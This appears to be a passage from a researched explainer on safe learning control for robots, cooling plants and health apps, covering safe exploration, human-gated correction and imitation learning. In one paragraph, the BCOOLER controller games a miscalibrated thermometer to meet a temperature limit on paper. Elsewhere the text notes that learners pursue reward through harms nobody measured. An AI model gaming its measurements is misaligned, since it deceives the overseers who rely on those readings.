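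All of that learning took place in simulation, and the policies were moved to the robots only after training. The results therefore show how trained policies behave, but give almost no evidence about exploring on a real machine. Mestres and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the conditions of the proof. A calculation with their formula shows why. For a policy with 100,000 adjustable numbers, a tolerance of 0.1, gradient estimates no larger than 1 and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per update, the formula requires about 440 million practice episodes before each update. They also found that a standard learner with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well at squatting, if someone had picked the right penalty. Nobody knows the right penalty beforehand, and trying several is practical only in a simulator.

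In SOOPER, SBSRL and the humanoid work, the proofs cover a version of the algorithm that needs unknown constants or an impractical number of samples, while the robot runs a looser version that behaves well in the tests. The proofs are still useful for design because they explain why the algorithm needs a pessimistic estimate or a margin, and the experiments confirm that removing it does damage. But a guarantee such as "safe with probability 95%" applies only to the idealised algorithm, and five good runs with a toy car are not enough to extend it to the version on the robot.

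### Harms outside the cost, and tasks with no safe start

Even if all its assumptions held, a safety guarantee would cover only the harms that someone had specified. Zhang and colleagues list what can go wrong when a robot touches things: too much force, force that rises too quickly, too much energy in an impact, a person feeling unsafe without being touched, and the robot failing to recognize that the surface in front of it is the painted one it was told to avoid. Combining these into a single cost requires deciding how much each counts, such as how a frayed cable compares with a frightened child, and makes them interchangeable within the budget.

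Wendl and colleagues argue that keeping cost separate from reward stops a learner from causing harm to improve its performance. This is right for harms included in the cost, but nothing limits other harms, and seeking reward may lead the learner to cause them. For example, if a quicker fold stretches the collar and nobody measures collars, the robot will learn the quicker fold.

Late measurement causes a related failure. Suppose the true cost so far is 9, but 3 of it is wear that will only show up at the next inspection. SOOPER's rule counts 6 and adds a remaining cost of 3, for a total of 9. This is within the budget of 10, so the rule lets the new policy continue, even though the true total would be 12.

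Safe exploration also requires a safe starting point, which is a setting for SafeOpt and a policy for SOOPER. Newer methods still need one. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) computes uncertainty differently but also begins from a set of settings known to be safe. Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration without prior knowledge ill-posed, because nothing could certify that even the first action is safe. They also show that the starting point limits what the learner can reach, just as the knob could never cross the dip. Their guarantee of a near-optimal result covers only policies connected to the starting ones by an unbroken chain of safe policies.

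A safe start is trivial for some machines. An arm above a table can stop, but a drone falls if it stops its motors, and a humanoid falls if it stops halfway through a step. One race car began with knowledge from a simulator, and the other with knowledge from recordings of real driving. Wendl and colleagues also trained a fallback policy purely on about ten minutes of recorded driving, but the policy that did the driving had come from their simulator. Both cars had to be reset to a starting position after every episode, and both teams name learning without resets as an open problem.

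A learner has a better starting point in a cooling plant than on a humanoid robot, because the plant already has a controller that has run for years without incident and operators who can say which temperatures must never occur.

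## What did it take to run a learner on a working plant?

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, used a learner to control two such cooling plants. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

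A chiller plant makes cold water. Pumps send the water through the building, where it absorbs heat from the air and comes back warm. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move that heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors. Running the towers harder uses more electricity but gives the chillers cooler water, so the chillers use less. The best balance depends on the weather, the demand for cooling and the number of machines running. Both sites had been using coarse, fixed rules to make these choices.

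### Why nobody modelled the buildings

Engineers can simulate a building's heat with physics software such as EnergyPlus, but they have to account for sunlight, outdoor air, lighting, computers and people, and then check and maintain a separate model for each building. Luo and colleagues thought this hard to justify for an older building that had no model yet, unless its owner was about to replace major equipment anyway. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025), a review of field tests, reports that in one commercial project that used an explicit model to plan ahead, building and integrating the model took 79 of 239 person-days. Such models also go out of date, because mineral scale and biofilm reduce a chiller's performance over months and a cleaning then restores it at once.

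Instead of a simulator, the team had less than a year of logs, which turned out to be poor training data. The old rules always did the same thing in the same situation, so many settings hardly ever changed. If a pump had never run at a different speed, for example, the logs couldn't show what effect that speed would have had. Neural networks trained on these logs predicted energy use well from the weather and the load, but their predictions didn't depend on the settings at all, so they were useless for choosing settings.

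Ordinary prediction error did not reveal this fault, so the team wrote a few dozen tests from engineering knowledge. For example, two chillers use more power than one at a load of 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts), but less at 800 tons. A network that predicted no change when someone switched a chiller off at low load failed the test. The combined score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new network. To raise it, the team cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50. They also discarded the old controller's data, though they had about ten times as much of it as of the learner's. Some exploration of the real plant was unavoidable, because they trained only on data from days when the learner was in control.

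### One decision every five minutes

The algorithm, BCOOLER, sets 12 controls, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. Every five minutes it generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy 59 fixed rules. Ten neural networks, identical except for their random starting weights and the order of their training data, each make 25 predictions for every combination. One prediction is the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 are the highest or lowest readings of sensors that have limits. The team retrained the networks every day.

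The average of the ten predictions is μ, and their standard deviation, σ, shows how much the networks disagree. A combination stays in the running only if, for every limit u,

$$\mu_c+\alpha\,\sigma_c\le u$$

with α set to 1. (For a lower limit the signs reverse.) Suppose the cold water may not exceed 45°F. A predicted 44°F passes if σ is 0.5, because the sum is 44.5, but fails if σ is 1.5.

BCOOLER then compares settings by their predicted energy use. Suppose setting A is predicted to draw 500 kilowatts with σ = 10, and setting B 490 kilowatts with σ = 30. In 95% of decisions, BCOOLER adds σ as a penalty, so A counts as 510 and B as 520, and it picks A. In the other 5%, about 14 decisions a day, it subtracts σ, so A counts as 490 and B as 460, and it makes a weighted random choice that favours B. The disagreement measured by σ therefore counts against a setting in most decisions, but in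 its favour when BCOOLER explores. It applies the sensor limits pessimistically in both cases.

This filter is much looser than the methods with proofs in the previous section. If the errors followed a bell curve and σ measured them correctly, a setting that only just passed the filter would still break the limit about one time in six. Luo and colleagues say that BCOOLER stays within the sensor limits if its predictions are right, and that the plants could tolerate small violations.

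The algorithm also left one large decision, how many chillers to run, to a rule the team wrote by hand. A chiller may switch on or off only once every two hours, so turning one off requires knowing that the rest will suffice until it can be turned on again. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

### The switch back to the old controller

The old controller remained in charge by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. The building management system then checked each command and could change it. Control returned automatically to the old controller if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permissible setting. DeepMind or Trane could also disconnect BCOOLER by hand. Trane then had to flip the switch again to give it back control.

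SOOPER, described earlier, switches to its fallback policy before the budget runs out, whereas BCOOLER's tolerance check acts after a limit has been broken. That is acceptable in a plant where a few minutes of slightly warm water do little harm, but it would be too late for a drone.

### Alternating days

The team alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site, because differences in weather would have skewed a comparison between one month under BCOOLER and the month before. Since a week has an odd number of days, strict alternation runs each controller on every day of the week once a fortnight. The team discarded the first two hours after every handover, when the previous controller's settings were still affecting the plant. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within each group, and weighted each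 difference by the time spent in that group.

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other. The team had tuned those rules beforehand, so they were harder to beat than the rules at an average plant. In the test with published results over time, the savings grew from month to month. The cause may have been more data, software fixes during the test, or the arrival of autumn. BCOOLER saved most in cool weather at low load, when the machines have spare capacity and there are more ways to run them. A plant that runs at full capacity all summer would probably save less.

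Khabbazi and colleagues provide an outside yardstick, though one of them works at Trane. They reviewed 104 peer-reviewed papers on field tests of advanced heating and cooling control and judged that 71% used methods that may give unreliable savings. They recommend three things:

- Measure the old controller in the real building. Building models often have errors as large as the 10–20% one hopes to save, so a simulated baseline can invent a saving or hide one.
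- Test for at least a week, and preferably a month or more. In homes, cost savings averaged 57% in shorter tests and 22% in longer ones.
- Control the whole building, or account for heat from next door. Tests in part of a commercial building reported average energy savings of 27%, against 13% for whole buildings.

Energy savings averaged 15% in the commercial tests that passed all three filters, so the chiller tests' 9% and 13% are believable. The chiller tests clearly pass the first two filters. The third is less clear, because the learner's objective counted only the chiller plant's energy. If warmer water made fans elsewhere in the building work harder, the extra energy they used would not be counted. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) shows how much measured savings can depend on which part of a building is included.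 In its simulated example, smarter heating of one quarter of a building cut the bill for that part by 18%. But heat leaked in from the other rooms, whose bill rose, and the whole building saved only about 1.5%. Nothing suggests an error of that size at the chiller plants, but measuring total building energy would have settled the question.

Switching controllers daily also has a weakness, because walls and floors can store heat for several days, longer than the two hours of data the team discarded. If BCOOLER left a building slightly warmer at midnight, the old controller had to remove the extra heat the next day, which made BCOOLER's energy use look too low and the old controller's too high. Longer turns would reduce this problem but make it harder to give both controllers similar weather.

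### The repairs

BCOOLER stayed within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Both broke some limits, partly because people had set them too tight. Facility managers can easily judge whether a situation is acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. One temperature limit was a nested formula of six other quantities, some of which the managers could change.

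Some limits contradicted one another, so no setting passed the filter and the old controller took over. Several times the team noticed the old controller doing something sensible that BCOOLER was not allowed to do, and they and Trane relaxed the limit. This was reasonable, but because people were adjusting the limits during the test, the violation rate is weaker evidence than the energy savings.

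Sensors also caused trouble. Some got stuck, jumped or reported physically impossible values, and some used different units from the limits. The team discovered certain faults only because BCOOLER had lost control of the plant. Once, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a discovery, which is correct if the supply thermometer was accurate. But if it read too low, the water was too warm even though every record showed it within the limit. A learner on a real plant can exploit a badly calibrated sensor in much the same way that a learner in a simulator can exploit the simulator's bugs.

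The team could not tell which of the many fixes mattered, because three months was too short to run versions with and without each fix side by side and average out the effects of the weather. They concluded that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked.

### A data centre that learned only from logs

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and used no exploration. They controlled the fans and water valves in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing site. They trained their policy entirely on 15 to 20 months of logs from each room.

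A learner trained on a fixed log may greatly overrate an action that nobody tried, and it gets no new data to correct the error. Zhan and colleagues therefore trained the policy to choose actions with high predicted reward that stayed close to the logged ones. They added a penalty wherever their model of the room's heat gave conflicting forward and backward predictions, which they took as a sign that the policy had reached situations the model couldn't predict reliably. On a small test rig with 22 servers, two more aggressive learners saved energy but let the air in front of the servers get too warm.

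The operator first let the policy control 4 of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, then 6, then all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the team observed no temperature violations, and efficiency improved by 14% to 21%. This efficiency measure compares the electricity used by the cooling units in the room with that used by the servers, and leaves out the chillers that make the cold water. In one room, the cooling units' use fell from about 4.4% to 3.4% of the servers' use, a saving of about 1% of the servers' consumption. The policy slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly, which could shift work to the chillers. The team checked the pump speed and water temperature around two handovers and found them stable.

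The comparison is weaker than the one at the chiller plants. The best results, with all units under control, come from comparing a few days in October and November with two days in May. In a longer test, the controllers ran one after the other for a single block of 14 days each, and the learner did better at every level of server load.

Several of the researchers work for Global Data Solutions, which also helped fund the study, and everyone behind the chiller paper worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane. Independent confirmation is scarce. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites the 14–21% figure but does not test it, and reports that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Meta, by contrast, trained in a simulator because it considered online learning a risk to thermal safety, according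 to its *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024).

Other industries are more hesitant. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes work at a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Canada, which had two years of readings from 480 sensors but no simulator. The learner predicts sensor values and doesn't control anything. The team used the logs to choose its learning rate, which engineers would otherwise have to find by trial on the plant. Neural networks that imitated the plant tended to break down after 50 to 100 simulated seconds. A simpler model, which looks up similar moments in the log and replays what came next, ran for 30,000 steps and mostly ranked the learning rates correctly. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues,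 2024) found that learning on real power systems is rare and mainly confined to low-risk cases such as building energy management.

### When the plant is a person

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys learners that act on people, where data are scarce and circumstances change between deployments. One example is HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that encourages physical activity. At set times each day, the algorithm decides whether to send a walking suggestion, using information such as where the person is and whether they are already moving. The first deployment was for sedentary adults in the American Midwest, the next two for adults with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and the fourth for adults with obesity in the Southwest.

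A chiller plant yields nearly 300 records a day, far more than one person does. A common remedy is to pool data from many users. This makes early decisions steadier but pulls them towards what suits the average person, so the app may send suggestions at bedtime to someone who works nights until it has enough of their own data. Sending nothing is a safe and easy fallback, but a person who gets too many badly timed messages may delete the app, and an operator can't undo that.

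Researchers often have to finalise the learning algorithm and its settings before a clinical trial starts, because changing them midway would invalidate the results. They can therefore change HeartSteps only between deployments, after analysing the previous one. Under that rule, the software fixes and relaxed limits that kept BCOOLER running would have had to wait for the next trial.

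## How far can copying a human expert go?

A shirt-folding robot has no old controller with years of logs, but people know how to fold shirts. They can steer the robot's arms by remote control while a computer records each camera image and the command that followed it. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on these pairs to predict what the person did. This is ordinary supervised learning, like training a program to label photographs, and it needs neither a reward nor a simulator. The policy also skips the random early attempts of trial and error and moves roughly like a skilled person from its first run on the real robot.

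### How small errors add up

Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action in 1% of the situations that occur in the demonstrations. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

A photo labeller with the same error rate would also get about one photo in 100 wrong, but only the robot's mistakes affect the next image. If the fingers close beside the hem instead of on it, the next image shows an empty gripper above a half-lifted shirt. The demonstrations may contain no such image, because the people didn't miss, in which case the policy's next action is little better than a guess.

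Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let C be the expected total cost of a run, where each step costs at most 1. Let T be the number of steps, π* the expert, and ε the policy's error rate in the expert's situations. Then

$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

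By step t, the policy has had t chances to make its first error, so the chance that it has left the demonstrated path is at most tε. In the worst case, it never gets back, and every later step is bad. Adding up tε over all T steps gives about T²ε/2, which is within the bound. With one error per 1,000 steps, a policy that never recovers loses about 5 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

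### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The same paper introduces DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm that collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run it, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, and leaving aside a constant, the bound becomes

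$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert in situations that the policy itself reaches. The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To prove the bound, we start with a run in which the expert chooses every action, then let the policy choose the first action, then the first two, and so on. Each action handed to the policy adds at most u, and only if the policy and the expert disagree there. After T changes, the policy chooses every action, and the total added cost is at most uTε.

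DAgger helps with mistakes that somebody can correct. If the expert can correct a missed grip within three steps, u is about 3, and 1% disagreement adds about 3 steps to a 100-step task. But if the wrong action knocks a glass off the table, nobody can undo it, so u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than for plain cloning.

### Who holds the steering wheel

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on video games, where crashes are harmless. On real hardware, step 2 lets a half-trained policy move the machine, so its mistakes have real consequences. DAgger can let the expert share control, with a weighted coin toss at every time step deciding whose action the machine carries out. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain why this works badly with people. A driver whose car responds to the wheel only some of the time feels a kind of lag and may start to overcorrect.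 If the car never responds, the driver gets no feedback. Either way, the recorded actions no longer reflect how that person normally drives.

In human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, the policy drives until the person sees trouble and chooses to take over. The person steers back to safety and then returns control. Only these interventions become new training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested plain cloning and two versions of DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The cloned policy left the road six times and hit one simulated car. The DAgger policy left the road once and hit one car, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. But the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each, and a car that leaves the road once per kilometre on average has about a 37% chance of driving a kilometre without leaving it. The result is some evidence against plain cloning, but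 it is not enough to rank the two versions of DAgger.

Human gating weakens DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because the proof needs the expert's answer in all the situations the policy reaches, not just those after a takeover. It also makes safety during training depend on a person's reaction time. Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where people can't quickly recognise danger and respond, and their car carried a separate safety driver throughout.

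The team also used the interventions to set a threshold for trusting the policy, which was a group of neural networks. They based the threshold on how much the networks disagreed whenever the human took over. In simulation, runs that began with disagreement above the threshold had 12 times the collision rate of runs that began below it.

### Does length matter after all?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the T² in the cloning bound comes largely from how earlier work scaled rewards and measured errors. If up to 1 unit of reward can be lost at each step, doubling the task's length doubles the possible loss. They instead define R as the maximum total reward in a run and treat it separately from the task's length.

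They also change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The older analysis counts wrong actions. The logarithmic loss penalises the policy more the less probability it gave to the expert's action, and its sum over a run measures how likely the policy was to produce the entire demonstration. The error that matters is then the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the run. Until the first departure the two runs are identical, so this chance is the same whether one follows the expert or the policy. For n demonstrations by an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability 1 − δ

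$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 1,400 demonstrations, the policy loses at most a tenth of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

The 63% calculation is still correct for a fixed error rate of 1%. But longer demonstrations contain more examples, and under these conditions the error rate per step falls as tasks get longer. If every step earns reward, R grows with T, so the bound grows linearly, as it does for DAgger when recovery is easy. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on this bound for every set of candidate policies.

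The result depends on conditions that a person teaching a robot often doesn't meet. One of the candidate policies has to match the expert exactly, but a person folding a shirt can feel the cloth, while the policy sees only camera images. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that without an exact match, errors under the logarithmic loss grow with task length again. If the expert varies their actions and every step earns reward, the growth can be quadratic again, even for interactive methods. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts each situation the expert labels instead of each full demonstration, and proves that by this count interaction beats cloning, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from.

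Robots have a further problem because a policy can't match an expert's joint angles exactly, as it could match a chess move. The small initial error can then grow. At 5% per step, an error of one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system has its own expert, whose corrections steady that system but would destabilise the other, so any smooth policy that imitates well will make errors grow in one of them.

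This is a worst case. Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking figure with continuous joint movements and found no extra loss on longer runs. However, their expert was a neural network with the same architecture as the imitator, so the imitator could in principle match it exactly.

Many robot policies use action chunking, predicting several actions at once and carrying them out before choosing again. This reduced the error in simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, but the reason is disputed. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that acting on older observations limits the growth of errors equally well. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small errors into the actions of cloned policies and found that choosing new actions afterwards rarely turned a growing error into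 one that clearly shrank. Goyal concludes that recovery needs explicit training. One way to provide it is to disturb the expert during some demonstrations, so that the recordings contain corrections. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain that this method supplies examples in the directions where errors grow most easily.

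### What the recordings leave out

Skilled people rarely fail, so their demonstrations contain few failures or recoveries, and filtering the data can remove some of those. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) kept only successful robot episodes below a certain length for the model's final training stage. This gives the model clean examples, but it probably discards many runs in which an operator fumbled and recovered. In *The Imitator Game* (2026), a test of robot imitation, one small contact error ruined the rest of the run on some real tasks. Examples of recovery might help with this kind of failure.

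Rare dangers are missing from demonstrations for a similar reason. If a child reaches into the workspace once in 10,000 folds, 100 demonstrations have about a 1% chance of including it. Operators also avoid risky situations when they can, as Kelly and colleagues point out, so there is the least data on situations where mistakes do the most harm.

Cloning also doesn't measure whether one fold is better than another. If remote control is clumsy and the operator needs 40 seconds per shirt, the policy learns to take about 40 seconds. Deliberately training a policy to improve on the operator requires some measure of success, which is why many teams follow cloning with reinforcement learning.

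### From one video to a robot's own movements

Remote-control demonstrations are slow to collect, whereas a video of a person doing the task takes a minute. But a person's arm and hand don't work like a robot's, so the robot still has to explore to adapt the movements. Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) try to make this exploration safe in *SafeMimic*. Their system splits a single video into stages such as "open the drawer", estimates the person's movements, and translates them into the robot's frame of reference. The robot then tries movements close to the person's.

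Before each movement, neural networks estimate the risk that each candidate movement will cause specific failures, such as a collision, too much force or a lost grip. Bahety and colleagues trained these networks in a simulator. The robot carries out the candidate with the lowest estimated risk. If every candidate looks too risky, it reverses its last movement and tries another way. If that keeps failing, it goes back and grips the object differently. In one task, holding a saucepan as the person did would have made the robot's arm hit the edge of the sink, so the robot switched to a grip from above.

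The robot attempted seven household tasks five times each. Copying the person's movements directly never completed a task, while SafeMimic completed each task in at least two of the five attempts. A human observer judged 14.2% of actions unsafe when the robot explored without the risk estimates, and 0.6% with them. Even at the lower rate, a robot taking 100 actions would have a 45% chance of at least one unsafe action, if unsafe actions were independent.

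The team also trained policies on the simulated data for placing objects and for opening and closing things. These performed poorly, so the simulator was good enough to teach the robot what to avoid but not how to do the task. The risk estimates cover only the failures the team listed beforehand, and reversing a movement doesn't help once the robot has dropped a plate.

### Unfamiliar rooms

The π0.5 model learned from about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. Black and colleagues tested it in three homes that were not in the training data, on tasks such as putting dishes in the sink, and reported consistent success. But they gave partial credit, so moving half the dishes counted as about 50%. The training data also included the same tasks performed elsewhere. Unfamiliar drawer handles caused trouble, and the robot sometimes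 opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. The model's commands went to the motors without a separate collision check.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. In September and October 2026, paid operators at 124 sites, including homes, offices and food courts, made up tasks using whatever objects were at hand. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI models with no special robot training. No system completed more than 13% of its tasks in any task category, such as stacking or handling cloth. Across all systems, the success rate fell from 31% on the tasks that operators rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest.

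Nguyen and colleagues also gave each vision-language-action model 100 demonstrations per task, recorded with the same robot in the same place as the test. π0.5 then succeeded in 84% of trials on a single-arm Franka robot and 94% on a two-armed one. The tasks differed from those the operators made up, so the demonstrations alone don't explain the improvement. The other four models learned from the same demonstrations but succeeded in only 16% to 54% of trials on the Franka. No model completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid robot. The evaluators had to stop two models on the two-armed robot for safety, one of them after a single trial.

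## Can robots improve by practising on real hardware under human correction?

A robot trained by behaviour cloning often gets most of a task right but fails at the hard part, such as pushing a memory card into its slot. It could practise that part on the real machine while a person stands by to take over. Human-gated DAgger, described earlier, does this, but it trains the policy only to copy the person's corrections. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024; not the Luo from the chiller tests) also score each attempt and train by reinforcement learning, so the policy can become better than the person correcting it. Several later teams compare their own systems with this one, called HIL-SERL.

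### HIL-SERL, step by step

1. An operator steers the robot through the task for about five minutes and presses a button whenever the task is complete. This yields about 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else. The team uses them to train a success detector, which is usually right at least 95% of the time.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations. They go into a demonstration buffer, which is simply a store of training data.
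3. The robot starts practising. Its policy chooses a movement ten times a second, and an attempt earns a reward only if the detector sees success.
4. The operator watches, and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble. The robot's own steps go into a second buffer, and the operator's steps go into both.
5. Meanwhile, a computer trains the policy on batches drawn half from each buffer and keeps sending the robot the latest version.
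6. As the policy improves, the operator intervenes less, and eventually not at all.

Drawing equally from the two buffers keeps the few good examples from being heavily outnumbered by failures in training. If the demonstrations contain 2,000 steps and the robot has collected 32,000 of its own, each demonstrated step is sampled 16 times as often as a step from practice.

The computer learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow action a in situation s. It moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step:

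$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

The policy then shifts towards actions with a higher Q. Repeating this many times passes the value of a final success back to the earlier movements that made it possible. Unlike cloning, it also favours speed, because γ is below 1. At γ = 0.97 and ten steps a second, inserting a memory card in 4.8 seconds is worth almost three times as much as inserting it in 8.3 seconds.

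Operators have to help sparingly. If they regularly take over for a long stretch and finish the task, the learner will overrate the situations it was in before the takeover, because those situations seem to lead to success.

An untrained policy may also command a movement straight into the table. Between the policy and the motors, a controller acts like a damped spring that pulls the gripper towards the commanded position, and the further away that position is, the harder it pulls. HIL-SERL caps the distance at Δ, which limits the force from the spring and damper to

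$$F\le k_p\,\Delta+2\,k_d\,\Delta\,f$$

where k_p is the stiffness, k_d the damping and f the controller's frequency, 1,000 times a second. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 10 cm below the table top would make the spring press with 100 newtons. With a cap of 1 cm, it presses with 10. A softer spring would be gentler too, but less accurate. The cap protects the arm and the table better than it protects the workpiece, because a force that is harmless to a table can still bend a connector pin. It was also absent from two fast tasks, in which the policy commanded forces directly.

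### How well it works, and where it failed

Luo and colleagues trained 12 policies for fitting parts to a computer motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard, passing an object between two arms, threading a timing belt over pulleys, flipping an object in a pan, and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Eleven policies took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train, and the timing belt policy took 6. Each policy then succeeded in all 100 of its test trials, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

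For ten of the tasks, the team also trained a policy with human-gated DAgger, using the same number of episodes and a similar amount of human correction. These policies succeeded 54% of the time on average, ranging from 2% on the timing belt to 95% on clipping a cable into place. The published average of 49.7% includes two more tasks, on which the comparison policy was trained by plain behaviour cloning. The DAgger policies took about 10 seconds per run, against less than 6 for HIL-SERL. Since both methods had similar human help, most of the difference probably comes from HIL-SERL's learning from reward.

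The corrections also mattered. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, reinforcement learning had a success rate of 100% on flipping the object, 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard. With neither, it failed every trial on all three tasks.

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) retested HIL-SERL with at most 45 minutes of training per task. HIL-SERL learned to put a peg in a hole almost perfectly, but it never managed to route a cable around a post and then plug in the end, with either two or three cameras. This shows that the short training times don't carry over to every task with a flexible object. HIL-SERL might still learn the cable task with more training, since the timing belt took six hours.

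Results from other retests of HIL-SERL vary widely. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported an 85% success rate on folding a towel. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported 0% on hanging up a bag of snacks, even though the operator was in control for more than 90% of the training. In that test, HIL-SERL had to learn its policy from scratch in 90 episodes in total, on a task that lasts up to a minute. Learning to insert the memory card had taken at least 320 attempts of ten seconds or less.

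Newer methods therefore start from a policy that can already do part of the task. Res-HIL clones a policy from 20 demonstrations, freezes it, and learns only a correction to add to each of its actions. The correction starts at zero, so the robot begins practice with the cloned policy's skill. On the cable task, Res-HIL raised the success rate from 46% to 88% with two cameras and from 70% to 100% with three.

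### RECAP: practising in batches

RECAP lets a large vision-language-action model learn from practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence (*π∗0.6*, 2025) used it to train π∗0.6, a descendant of the π0.5 model discussed earlier. Their robots folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso.

The robot first attempts a task many times, in some cases with an operator who can take over, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. From these labels, a second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps. The prediction makes it possible to judge short stretches of an attempt:

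$$A_t=V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)-N$$

Here V is the negative of the predicted number of remaining steps, o is the observation, N is 50, and A is called the advantage. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The robot has got 100 steps closer to finishing in only 50 steps, so the advantage is +50. If the prediction is still 1,000, because the robot spent the time fumbling with a sleeve, the advantage is −50.

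The team then labels roughly the best 40% of the robot's actions as positive and the rest as negative. For T-shirts, they labelled only the best 10% as positive, because the policy was already reliable and they wanted it to be faster. Human corrections always count as positive. The policy trains on all the data, with the label added to its input as text, and at test time it always receives the positive label. Failed attempts are useful too, because they teach the policy which actions belong to the negative label.

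Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on both espresso making and a varied laundry task. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. On a test that required the collar of a T-shirt to face up, the final policy succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this result to reinforcement learning without any intervention data, but their appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections collected for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much human correction contributed.

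One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, though not necessarily without mistakes. If each double espresso took the full 200 seconds allowed, the robot would attempt 234 in that time, and a 90% success rate would mean about 23 failures.

RECAP collects a batch of attempts, retrains the policy, and sends the robot back to work, whereas HIL-SERL updates its policy while the robot moves. A round of T-shirt folding with RECAP, for example, consisted of 300 attempts across four robots. Amin and colleagues chose batches for convenience and would like to move to continuous learning. Batches have a safety advantage, though, because engineers can test each new policy before it controls a robot near people.

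### When the corrections are poor

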